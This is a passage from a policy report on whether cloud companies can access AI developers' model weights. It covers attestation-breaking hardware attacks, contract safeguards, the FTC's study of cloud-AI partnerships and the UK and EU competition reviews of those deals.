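| Flaw in AMD's security processor (fixes dated December 2025) | Physical access | Potentially, control over the component that signs attestations | AMD: out of scope, but it issued fixes |
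| Fabricked (April 2026) | Control of the server's start-up software, with no physical access | Secrecy and attestation in AMD's SEV-SNP | AMD issued fixes |

TEE.fail matters most for AI because it affected the newest processors and, through them, Nvidia's AI chips. Researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted the secret keys that sign attestations. With those keys, an attacker could run AI work without protection while the customer's checks showed a secure machine, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. The keys gave the researchers roughly the power that Amazon and Google have by design over attestations for their own chips.

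Intel and AMD did not dispute the results. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its position that such physical attacks were out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for planning no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a complete fix would require new processors, because the weakness lies in how existing ones encrypt memory.

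For most customers, the companies' position is reasonable. An attacker has to get into a guarded data centre and work on the right server, so *TEE Anchor* treats machines in cloud companies' buildings as better protected. A hospital that worries about hackers gains a lot from an enclave with this weakness. But a developer that worries about its host gains much less, because the guards work for the host. Asad and colleagues point out that SEV-SNP treats the cloud company as untrusted when it operates the hypervisor but as trusted when it keeps the hardware. The low price of the equipment makes little difference to such a developer, since a host worth trillions of dollars could also afford an expensive attack.

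The Fabricked attack undermined even the protection that AMD does promise. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed that a malicious host could use software alone to read and change protected memory and forge attestations, with a method that worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. They told AMD in August 2025, but customers had no warning until April 2026, when AMD published its guidance and the flaw became public. Customers then depended on their cloud company to install the fix, although a developer can program its key server to refuse machines whose attestations show outdated software.

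There is less public research on TPUs and Trainium, but this is weak evidence that they are safer. Google and Amazon keep these chips mainly in their own data centres, so a university cannot easily buy one and take it apart, as it can with an Intel or AMD server.

### Contracts, guards and the developer's own buildings

Where the hardware still requires trust in the host, the developer has to rely on rules about people and buildings. Amazon's promise that its staff cannot access customers' machines is part of its service terms for Nitro, so breaking it would be a breach of contract. A developer with a multi-billion-dollar order can ask for more specific terms. It might require the host to vet everyone with physical access to the servers, destroy failed drives on site, report every unplanned repair and never let a technician open a machine alone. It would also want the right to send its own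 inspectors without notice.

These terms work only if the developer can find out when the host breaks them. Access logs help most when each entry goes straight to the developer's own systems, because a host that keeps the only copy can edit it. To interpret the logs and judge an unfamiliar repair, the developer also needs staff with the expertise that some of Microsoft's "digital escorts" lacked.

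A developer that rents an entire building or hall could post its own guards there, seal the server cabinets and install cameras that the host does not control. The host's technicians would then need the developer's permission to enter. These precautions restrict physical access, which confidential computing does not address, so the two measures work better together. Such an arrangement would be impractical for a managed service spread across dozens of regions, where one developer's model may share a hall with the workloads of thousands of other customers.

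A developer can remove the host altogether by building its own data centre, as Anthropic has begun to do. Anthropic would still buy or lease chips from companies that control the chips' built-in software, and it would have to hire and vet the data centre's staff itself. As a new operator, it might at first run a less secure building than Amazon does. It also cannot move everything soon, because it has long spending commitments to its cloud suppliers. It could instead keep its most capable unreleased models in its own buildings and use the cloud companies for models it already sells, whose theft would usually do less harm.

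## What the US antitrust authorities examined

Cloud companies and AI developers keep most of their contract terms secret, but the FTC can order them to hand over documents. In 2024 it used that power to study Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its January 2025 staff report describes in detail what the cloud companies learned from the developers they had invested in, but does not examine whether those companies could steal the developers' model weights.

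### How the FTC studied the partnerships

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC require a company to answer written questions about its business, its management and its relations with other companies. The FTC can do this without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. It may publish what it learns if that serves the public interest, but it must protect trade secrets and confidential financial information.

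In January 2024 the FTC sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. It chose their three partnerships because, according to press reports, they were the largest of their kind. The FTC demanded the agreements, along with documents on why the companies had made them, how much influence each investor had over the developer and how the deals might affect competition. It asked no questions about security. The demand for agreements would have covered a contract clause about protecting weights, but not a data centre's access logs.

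The companies supplied information until September 2024, so the study covers an early stage of these deals. Google's reported investment in Anthropic was then about $2.55 billion, less than a tenth of what it had invested by November 2026.

FTC staff removed names and blacked out many passages. They often wrote that "at least one" cloud company had done something, so readers cannot tell which of Amazon, Google and Microsoft did it.

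### What the cloud companies learned

#### Models and methods

Internal documents indicated that the partnerships would give the cloud companies direct access to the specifications of leading models and to the methods for developing, testing and deploying them. Early in one partnership, the cloud company's list of possible joint work included "pretraining algorithmic insights" (lessons about the first and largest stage of training) and making the partner's models available for research.

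At least one cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. Executives at one company agreed that it made little sense to both pay for a partner's models and develop their own. These documents help explain what a host might gain from a partner's technology, and they show that it could get much of this with the developer's consent.

The staff listed AI models among the things that partners shared, sometimes under "explicit model sharing agreements". They did not specify whether a cloud company received the weights or could only send questions to a model on the developer's servers. Either arrangement would let the company's researchers study the model's behaviour, but they would need the weights to run it without the developer.

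To illustrate how far such access could go, the staff cited Satya Nadella's remark that Microsoft had the rights to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. He was speaking in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nadella added that Microsoft could do the partnership's work by itself, saying, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". He did not mention weights, and he had a reason to reassure customers. But Microsoft already operated the computers that ran OpenAI's models, and the licence terms OpenAI published two years later support his claim about rights.

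#### Engineers inside the partner company

At least one partnership allowed the companies to exchange employees, who could spend most of their time on the partner's teams. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology and intellectual property. Another document described interest in having senior engineers work with the partner to speed up inference, support training and research new model designs.

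An engineer trying to make a model run faster usually needs to run it, so they may get permission to use the weights. Hardware that keeps out unauthorised staff would not stop this engineer from learning how the model works. The developer would have to limit what each visiting engineer can open, and rely on confidentiality agreements to cover what the engineer remembers.

#### Training on a partner's outputs

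At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. It wrote internally that this "could both accelerate our development efforts" and help it judge the value of high-quality training data. The staff did not report whether the company carried out the plan or whether its contract allowed it.

Training on another model's answers can transfer some of that model's abilities without anyone copying its weights. Encrypting only the weights does not prevent this. A developer would also have to hide the answers from the host, or forbid their use by contract and find a way to detect a breach.

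One company's internal document described the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research efforts. The staff quoted only the word "cloning" and applied it to research, not to models. They did not say whether the warning came from a developer or a cloud company. The document is evidence that someone in these partnerships worried about imitation, but it does not establish that any took place.

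#### Customers and revenue

A company that sells many developers' models through its cloud can see which ones its customers use and how much, even if it owns no shares in the developers. At least one cloud company compared customers' use of its own models with their use of other developers' models, and used the results in business decisions. Microsoft's catalogue had nearly 1,700 models by mid-2024, most of them from developers outside the three partnerships.

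Some cloud partners learned more than they could have seen on their own platforms. At least one knew how many customers bought directly from the AI developer, and documents also described weekly revenue figures. In at least one case, the contract required the companies to exchange financial and performance data. Another document described a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for predicting what computing equipment AI would need.

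The usage data came from running a marketplace, and the revenue data came from the partnership. If Amazon sold its Anthropic shares but kept selling Claude on Bedrock, it would still see how Bedrock's customers used Claude. It might stop receiving reports on Anthropic's other business, depending on which contract entitled it to them.

One partnership also effectively required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud as up to date as those on its own service. If the cloud company runs the model, as Amazon does on Bedrock, a term like this puts each new set of weights on that company's machines by launch day, so the developer cannot wait a few months to see whether the host's security is good enough.

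### What the staff did not examine

The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They also did not clear the partnerships, because they had not done a formal legal or economic analysis. To judge the effect on competition, they would have needed evidence from other companies in the market as well as from the five that received orders.

The published text mentions weights only to explain the difference between open and closed models, and does not discuss stealing or protecting them. One footnote cites *Frontier Model Security*, a 2023 Anthropic post about protecting advanced models from theft, but only to support the point that models are valuable intellectual property. The passages the staff redacted may contain relevant material, but the staff published no conclusions about it.

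The FTC omitted this because, as an antitrust authority, it was asking whether Amazon, Google or Microsoft gains an unfair advantage over other companies. Access that a developer has agreed to can create that advantage just as theft can, and it is easier to find because contracts record it. A security review would start with unauthorized access.

The concerns about unfair use and theft overlap inside the cloud company. In a blog post accompanying the report, FTC staff raised a question for future work about how cloud companies share information between their cloud teams, their investment divisions and the teams developing their own AI. The cloud team runs the machines that hold a partner's weights, and the AI team would benefit most from studying those weights. A strict barrier between the teams would make both unfair use and theft harder, although senior executives could still order staff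 to cross it.

### The two partial dissents

The commissioners voted 5–0 to let the staff publish the report, according to the FTC. But the two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from Section 5, which discusses the partnerships' possible effects.

Ferguson set out his reasons in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). The study had taken about a year and covered only three partnerships, so he thought it could not support broad conclusions about the AI industry or even those partnerships. The staff had acknowledged that they could not analyse the effect on competition, and he thought the FTC should not have published speculation about it. He advised readers to skip Section 5 or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

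Ferguson still thought the facts worth publishing. He wanted the FTC to make sure that large technology companies did not control AI developers in order to weaken future competitors. He also warned that hasty regulation could stifle the technology or drive its development to hostile countries.

Holyoak shared these concerns about Section 5. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), she suggested that future work might examine whether contracts between cloud companies and developers contain terms or design requirements that restrict speech in consumer products. This is closely related to a host's power over the answers customers receive, though she was concerned with agreed terms, not with a host secretly altering a model.

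Neither commissioner objected to Section 4, which contains the findings on model access, embedded engineers and training on outputs. The "cloning" remark and the data on platform use are in Section 5. Ferguson's criticism is persuasive against that section's predictions, such as that a cloud company might limit computing resources for its partner's competitors. It is less persuasive against quotations from the companies' own documents, which remain evidence whatever the staff inferred from them.

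### What the FTC has done since

Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman, but the agency appears to have brought no case over the three partnerships by early December 2026. Its most prominent recent investigation of AI developers concerns how their models behave. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that it covers those two developers and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency is examining whether increasingly autonomous AI systems could put consumers at risk. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that in October it sent both companies subpoenas for records on safety incidents. None of these accounts describes an inquiry into who owns the developers or hosts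 their weights.

News organisations reported in November 2024 that the FTC had opened a separate, broad antitrust investigation into Microsoft's cloud, software-licensing and AI businesses. Such an investigation could cover Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI, but the FTC has not published findings about that relationship beyond the 2025 staff report.

The 2024 study included no chip makers. In June of that year, newspapers reported that the FTC and the Justice Department had divided the work, with the Justice Department taking the lead on Nvidia. Neither agency appears to have published a comparable study of chip makers' investments in AI developers. Such a study might show that an investor favoured some customers when chips were scarce. It would probably show less about custody of model weights, because Nvidia does not normally run the servers that hold them.

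### The attempt to make Google sell its AI stakes

The US government came closest to separating a cloud company from an AI developer in a case about internet search. In August 2024 a federal court found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the text advertisements beside search results. The Justice Department and a group of states then had to propose remedies.

The US antitrust authorities' first proposal, in November 2024, would have barred Google from holding any interest in companies that competed with it in search, including those whose AI products answer users' queries. The government intended this to cover Google's investment in Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *DOJ Proposal in Antitrust Case Aims to Undo Google-Anthropic Partnership*.

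In February 2025 an AI company in which Google had invested, presumably Anthropic, objected to a forced sale of Google's shares. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), the company argued that a forced sale would reduce its market value and make it harder to develop new products. It said this would strengthen its much larger competitors and cause the kind of harm to competition that the government wanted to prevent. The company had an obvious interest in keeping a wealthy investor. But a forced seller often has to accept a low price, and a low price for Google's shares could have made it harder for the company to raise money from anyone else.

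The government dropped the demand on 7 March. Evidence gathered since November indicated that a ban could have "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space", according to the Justice Department's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025). The government was still concerned that Google might use its money to influence AI companies, so it asked for advance notice of future investments instead. Bloomberg Law (2025) reported in *Google Can Keep Anthropic AI Investment Under Antitrust Plan* that Google could keep its existing stakes, including the one in Anthropic.

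Selling the shares would not by itself have removed Claude from Google's servers. Google would have been a host without a stake, like SpaceX, and Anthropic would still have depended on Google's machines. Google would have lost some influence over Anthropic and one financial reason to protect Anthropic's weights. The court would have had to end the hosting contracts to end Google's custody of the weights, and Anthropic would then have needed replacement computing capacity.

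In September 2025 the court refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and instead banned exclusive contracts, among other limits on its conduct, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). Google kept its Anthropic shares and has since bought more.

Both sides have appealed. The government wants to overturn the part of the ruling that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google disputes the finding that it broke the law (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). Both asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). These reported arguments concern Google's search business, so the appeal seems unlikely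 to revive the proposal that Google sell its AI stakes.

### Why merger filings can miss these deals

US authorities usually learn about large takeovers through the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, which requires companies planning certain large acquisitions to notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait before completing the deal. The rules mainly cover purchases of voting shares and assets because these are the usual ways to take over a company.

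In 2024 the basic size threshold was $119.5 million. Amazon's additional $4 billion investment in Anthropic that November was more than 30 times as large, but size alone does not trigger a filing. The type of investment matters too:

| What the cloud company obtains | Merger filing normally required? |
|---|---|
| Voting shares worth more than the threshold | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
| Non-voting shares | No |
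| Notes convertible into shares | Not at purchase, but possibly on conversion into voting shares |
| Exclusive licence to a model | Possibly, because it may count as buying an asset |
| Non-exclusive licence to a model | No |
| Contract to host a model | No |

Amazon bought convertible notes from Anthropic, and its Anthropic shares carry no ordinary voting rights. A cloud company can therefore own a large part of a developer, sell the developer's models and hold their weights without having to make a merger filing for any of these.

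Large technology companies made many unreported acquisitions before the AI partnerships began. In 2021 the FTC published a study of 616 such deals by Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft over nearly a decade. Most were small, but 94 exceeded the size threshold and did not require a filing for other reasons. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said the agency might have created loopholes that let deals "fly under the radar".

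In 2024 Microsoft made a different kind of deal with the AI company Inflection, as did Amazon with Adept and Google with Character.AI. The larger companies hired the founders and other staff and licensed the technology for a fee, but did not buy the companies. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion. A licence like this can include the right to run a model, so the larger company may be able to use the weights without owning shares in the developer.

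A deal that needs no filing can still break antitrust law, and the authorities can investigate it after it closes. But they have to learn about it from the press, a complaint or a study like the FTC's, and by then the weights may already be on the investor's servers. Even a filing might not help with security, because merger reviewers look for harm to competition and normally have no reason to ask who can read a server's memory.

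If Amazon sold a large block of its non-voting Anthropic stock to an unrelated investment fund, the shares would generally become voting shares under Anthropic's share rules, and the fund might have to file a notice with the government. That notice would concern a fund that has never held Claude's weights, yet the government received no such notice of the contracts that put the weights on Amazon's machines.

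## How the UK competition authority judged the partnerships

British merger law reaches further than the American filing rules because it can cover a deal in which nobody buys voting shares. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which applies that law, decided four cases about partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers in 2024 and 2025. In each case it concluded that it had no power to review the deal, so it never decided whether the deal harmed competition.

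### When a partnership counts as a merger

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can review a deal only if it meets three conditions:

1. One company gains control over another, or moves up to a higher level of control.
2. The company coming under control has enough UK turnover (more than £70 million in the 2024 cases), or the two companies together account for at least 25% of the supply of some product or service in the UK and the deal adds to that share.
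3. The deal is recent. The CMA normally has four months to act after the deal takes place or after it learns the important facts, whichever is later.

Control has three levels:

| Level | What the investor can do |
|---|---|
| Material influence | Influence the company's policy to a significant degree |
| De facto control | Determine the company's policy without a majority of votes |
| Legal control | Outvote everyone else, usually with a majority of the votes |

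"Policy" means how the company behaves in its market, including its strategy and commercial goals. An investor creates a new merger if it moves from material influence to de facto control, but not if it spends more money and stays at the same level. There is no sharp line between the two levels, and the CMA looks at how a relationship works in practice as well as at the contracts.

A company does not need shares in another to have material influence over it. Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* explains that a commercial agreement can be enough, for example if it makes one company economically dependent on the other. In principle, the CMA could find that SpaceX had material influence over Anthropic just by renting it computers.

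If a deal meets all three conditions, the CMA asks whether it may substantially reduce competition in the UK. It reached that stage with Microsoft's hiring of former Inflection staff, which it cleared in September 2024, as Silicon UK's *CMA Drops Microsoft’s OpenAI Probe Amid Government Growth Focus* recounts. The four partnerships never got that far:

| Partnership | Decision | Material influence? | Why the CMA closed the case |
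|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | 17 May 2024 | No | No control at any level |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Not decided | Turnover and share of supply too low |
| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No | No control at any level |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Yes, since 2019 | No increase to de facto control |

### The three decisions of 2024

#### Microsoft and Mistral

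The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) set out its approach to cloud hosting in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024). Mistral, a French developer founded in 2023, had agreed to use Microsoft's Azure cloud and to offer its leading commercial models there. Microsoft bought €15 million of bonds that could be converted into shares.

The CMA reasoned that an agreement to supply compute can give the supplier material influence over a developer if it makes the developer so dependent that the supplier can affect its commercial policy. The two warning signs it named were exclusivity that locks the developer in and terms that limit the developer's commercial freedom, such as a restriction on how it sells its technology. The CMA applied the same reasoning to agreements under which a cloud company sells a developer's models.

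Mistral did not depend on Microsoft in this way. Azure supplied a fairly modest part of the compute Mistral had under contract, and Mistral also sold its models through Amazon's Bedrock and other services. The bonds Microsoft held would have converted into less than 1% of Mistral, with no board seat or special veto.

#### Amazon and Anthropic

By the time of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decision *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic and become its main cloud provider. Amazon also had the right to advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA blacked out a further right in the full decision but described it in its *Summary of phase 1 decision*. Anthropic had to tell Amazon first about any possible change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer.

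Amazon also had a non-exclusive licence to use Anthropic's models in its own services. Amazon explained that its engineers would use them through Bedrock. This suggests that the licence let Amazon use Claude as a service but not take the weights and develop them further.

The CMA thought that compute supply, distribution and the advisory rights could all contribute to material influence, which Amazon had consistently denied having. The CMA did not decide whether Amazon had such influence, because the partnership met neither size threshold for review. Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million, and the two companies did not supply 25% of the market under any definition the CMA tried.

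#### Google and Anthropic

Google's investment also failed the turnover test, but this time the CMA did decide whether the investor had influence. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. Google had non-voting shares and no board seat, and its agreements did not require Anthropic to get Google's consent before acting.

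A side letter from October 2022 gave Google the right to consult Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA discovered the letter only in April 2024, while investigating Amazon. The CMA gave the right little weight because other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's.

Anthropic also appeared to have avoided depending on one company. It got compute from both Amazon and Google and raised money from a range of investors. The law firm Weil interprets the decision as based mainly on the agreements being non-exclusive, although the CMA noted that a supplier without exclusivity can still have material influence.

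Internal documents showed a lot of contact between Google and Anthropic, but most of it was technical and about carrying out their agreements. The CMA therefore saw this contact as little evidence that Google was steering Anthropic's business.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA began looking into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI on 8 December 2023, weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft had supported Altman's return, and the CMA thought Microsoft's control over OpenAI might have increased. The CMA worried that Microsoft could keep OpenAI's models from rival cloud companies and software makers.

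The CMA started from the premise, which Microsoft acknowledged, that Microsoft had had material influence since its first investment in 2019. The CMA would have power over the deal only if it found that Microsoft had since gained de facto control. It examined three sources of influence.

#### Investment and governance

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI but had few formal rights over it. It could not appoint a director. Earlier agreements had allowed it to appoint one to the non-profit's board, but it never did. From December 2023 to July 2024, it could send a non-voting observer.

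Microsoft's practical influence over OpenAI was greater. According to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft was regularly in contact with OpenAI's managers and at times used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy.

A submission by civil-society groups, published by the free-expression organisation Article 19 (2024), argued that in the Altman affair Microsoft had effectively forced OpenAI's board to back down, and that it "ultimately pulls the strings" at the company. The CMA, which had read the companies' internal documents, described Microsoft as an influential actor but not a driver of events. The board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal, and Microsoft had little direct contact with the directors afterwards.

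The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned to OpenAI without Microsoft, which hired him temporarily and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff. But most of the staff had also threatened to resign. The episode shows that Microsoft could make a decision very hard for the board to stick to, but not that Microsoft could make the decision itself.

By early 2025 OpenAI was also less dependent on Microsoft's money, having raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia. Its board had grown from four members to ten.

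#### Supply of compute

The CMA found that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI because it had for years been OpenAI's only supplier of compute. Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with companies that used other clouds, but the CMA redacted the details of that conduct.

On 21 January 2025, six weeks before the decision, Microsoft announced looser terms for OpenAI. Microsoft would have the first chance to supply any new capacity OpenAI wanted, and OpenAI could buy whatever Microsoft did not supply elsewhere. OpenAI could also build capacity with other companies, mainly for research and training, which let it pursue the Stargate data-centre project. Microsoft remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API.

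The CMA based its overall conclusion "particularly" on recent developments that reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for compute. But it found that Microsoft could still use compute to exert a high degree of influence.

#### Intellectual property

Microsoft had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, with exceptions that included AGI. (It has since agreed to a non-exclusive licence.) Some of OpenAI's commercial plans also required Microsoft's consent. Both companies played a part in three episodes that the CMA described:

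- In early 2023 OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company appears to have built its product through OpenAI's ordinary API.
- Apple approached OpenAI about putting ChatGPT into its devices. Microsoft seems to have been content with this deal, which went ahead.
- In late 2024 OpenAI decided not to pursue a plan that the CMA did not identify.

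OpenAI also made decisions that did not suit Microsoft. It launched a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's customers and connected ChatGPT to Google Drive, a rival to Microsoft's file-storage service.

#### OpenAI's change of position

At first OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had neither de facto control nor material influence. In September 2024 it gave a different account, describing Microsoft's position in relation to "five critical inputs". The CMA blacked out the names of all five and OpenAI's description of Microsoft's power over them, but it called them potential levers and wrote that OpenAI had given examples of Microsoft using them. It refers readers to another part of the decision for those examples, and the three episodes above come from that part.

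OpenAI wanted to restructure at that point, which gave it a reason to make Microsoft look powerful. It told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights over the restructuring to gain more influence. But the CMA also drew on both companies' internal documents, and contrasted numerous instances in them with the similar account of the consent terms that they had given it early on.

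#### Why influence since 2019 left no case to review

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI, but that Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's policy. Microsoft therefore still had the same level of control it had reached in 2019. This meant there was no new merger, and the deadline for reviewing the original one had passed years before.

The CMA did not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in 2019 because the AI industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a note about its new $10 billion investment. The CMA again decided not to investigate, this time because Microsoft probably already had material influence over OpenAI. Microsoft had gained that influence while OpenAI was too small to attract attention, and it was now too late for the CMA to review it.

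The same could happen with Amazon and Anthropic. Anthropic would almost certainly meet the turnover test today. But if Amazon already had material influence in 2024, the CMA could open a new case over its later investments only if they gave Amazon de facto control.

Parliament has changed the thresholds so that, since January 2025, the CMA can also review some deals in which one company alone supplies at least 33% of a product or service in the UK and has more than £350 million of UK turnover, provided the other company has a connection with the UK. This makes it easier for the CMA to review a cloud company's investment in a small developer early, but it still has to find a change in control.

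The CMA stressed that its decision "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise" from the partnership. It had not tested its concern about rivals' access to OpenAI's models because it had no power to do so.

The CMA also judged the partnership only in its current form, and did not say whether Microsoft had de facto control of OpenAI before January 2025. The law firm Macfarlanes suggests in *Open and shut?* that the companies may have changed their terms partly in response to the investigation. If they did, the CMA helped to loosen Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing without ruling against Microsoft.

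### What the reasoning means for custody

In the OpenAI case, the CMA recorded that OpenAI had to host all its models and services on Azure alone. This meant that Microsoft's machines held every working copy of OpenAI's weights. The CMA treated the arrangement as a commercial restriction on OpenAI, and its published reasoning does not cover who at Microsoft could read the weights or what stopped those people from copying them.

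The threat to cut a developer off is the only one of a host's powers that fits easily into the CMA's test for influence over the developer's policy, because the threat can change what the developer decides to do. Secretly copying the weights would not count as influence, because it would leave that policy unchanged.

The amount of compute a host supplies is also a poor guide to whether it holds a developer's weights. Azure's modest share of Mistral's compute was good evidence that Mistral could do without Microsoft. But a host that runs 5% of a developer's work may still need a complete copy of the weights.

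The CMA treated Anthropic's use of both Amazon and Google as evidence against a finding of influence, even though it meant that two companies held the model weights instead of one. The technical contacts that the CMA found unimportant to Anthropic's business policy matter most for custody of the weights.

A host could therefore hold every copy of a developer's weights without giving the CMA grounds to intervene if the developer had too little UK business or could easily switch hosts, or if the host had gained its influence years earlier, as Microsoft had.

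Like the FTC, the CMA is a competition authority, and the UK reviews deals for national security under a separate law. In a full merger review, the CMA could still consider whether a cloud company might use a rival AI developer's weights to compete unfairly. But it could open that review only if the cloud company had some control over the developer other than holding its weights.

### The charge of political pressure

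Two months before the OpenAI decision, the government removed the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, because it was unhappy with his response to its call for ideas on economic growth. His interim replacement was Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon UK. In February 2025 the business secretary told the CMA to be "more agile" and "less risk averse", according to Silicon UK.

Rosa Curling, co-executive director of the campaign group Foxglove, told the BBC that the CMA had sat on the case for over a year and then dropped it within weeks of Gurr's arrival (*UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*). She called this a sign that large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator.

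The CMA answered by pointing to a post by Joel Bamford, its head of mergers. He wrote that the case had taken so long because the partnership kept changing, and that the decision did not give it a "clean bill of health". The CMA had to stay within the powers Parliament gave it.

The BBC also noted that the CMA had closed similar cases while Bokkerink was chair. The legal obstacle predated those closures. When the CMA declined to investigate in February 2023, it relied on the fact that Microsoft had held influence since 2019. Gurr's former employer competes with Microsoft and had no obvious reason to want this result.

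These facts make the charge look weak, but they do not disprove it. Deciding when a high degree of influence amounts to control takes judgement, and the CMA redacted much of the evidence that outsiders would need to check its judgement. Macfarlanes thought the facts appeared to support the decision, but added that the CMA might have been relieved to avoid a contentious review while the government was focused on growth.

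### Measures for the cloud market

The CMA also has powers over whole markets, even where there is no merger. In July 2025 it finished an investigation of cloud services begun in October 2023. It found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power, and that fees for moving data out and poor connections between clouds made it hard for customers to switch. According to City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful” cloud dominance*, the CMA thought AI had so far had a limited effect on competition between clouds, but expected the effect to grow because cloud companies and AI developers were so closely linked.

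In the Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud services market investigation*, the group that ran the inquiry also recommended that the authority consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on how they treat customers and competitors.

The board of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) chose a softer approach on 31 March 2026. According to *CMA announces package of actions on business software and cloud services*, Amazon and Microsoft would reduce the fees and improve the connections, and the board would check progress after six months. Tech Policy Press points out that these commitments are not binding. The board also opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software.

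The argument about political pressure has more support here. The CMA's board did not follow its inquiry group's recommendation, and Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* lists the government's instructions on growth among the factors behind the decision. According to Macfarlanes, the CMA cited changes in the market, including steps Amazon and Microsoft were taking. Gurr did not take part in the decision.

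By October AWS and Microsoft had dropped the fees for customers who move their data to another provider and had begun connecting their data centres directly to their rivals', starting with Google's. The CMA still wanted them to make it easier for customers to manage logins across clouds, and it did not rule out a full investigation (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, 2026). The CMA also proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, partly to check whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot. It must decide by 13 February 2027 (Competition and Markets Authority, *Proposed decision*, 2026).

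These measures help a business that wants to move its files, or to use Claude on one cloud while keeping its databases on another. They do much less for an AI developer that wants to leave its host. At a typical list price of about 9 cents a gigabyte, moving a one-terabyte model to another cloud would have cost about $90 before the fees fell. The developer's main obstacles are its spending commitments and the shortage of chips elsewhere.

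### The European Commission and the German authority

The European Commission and Germany's Federal Cartel Office also declined to treat Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a reviewable merger. Fortune (2024) reported that the Commission saw no need for a formal investigation because the deal fell short of a takeover. EU merger law requires decisive influence over a company, a stricter test than the UK's material influence. The German office decided in November 2023 that Microsoft had gained significant influence over OpenAI in 2019, but that OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany at the time, a timing problem much the same as the CMA's.

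The European Commission has gone further than the CMA on cloud services. In June 2026 it took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds were "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest digital platforms. Neither met the law's usual thresholds for users and revenue, but they were the two largest cloud providers in the EU (The News International, *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The Commission made the designations final on 8 December (European Commission, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

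## Whether US national-security review reaches custody of weights

The competition authorities left security to other reviewers. For investments in American companies, the main one is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury secretary. CFIUS can demand changes to a deal, and the president can block a deal or order the investor to undo it, even years later if CFIUS never cleared it. These powers cover only foreign investors, so CFIUS cannot review the stakes that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia own in AI developers, even if those companies hold the developers' model weights on their servers.

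### Who counts as foreign, and what counts as control

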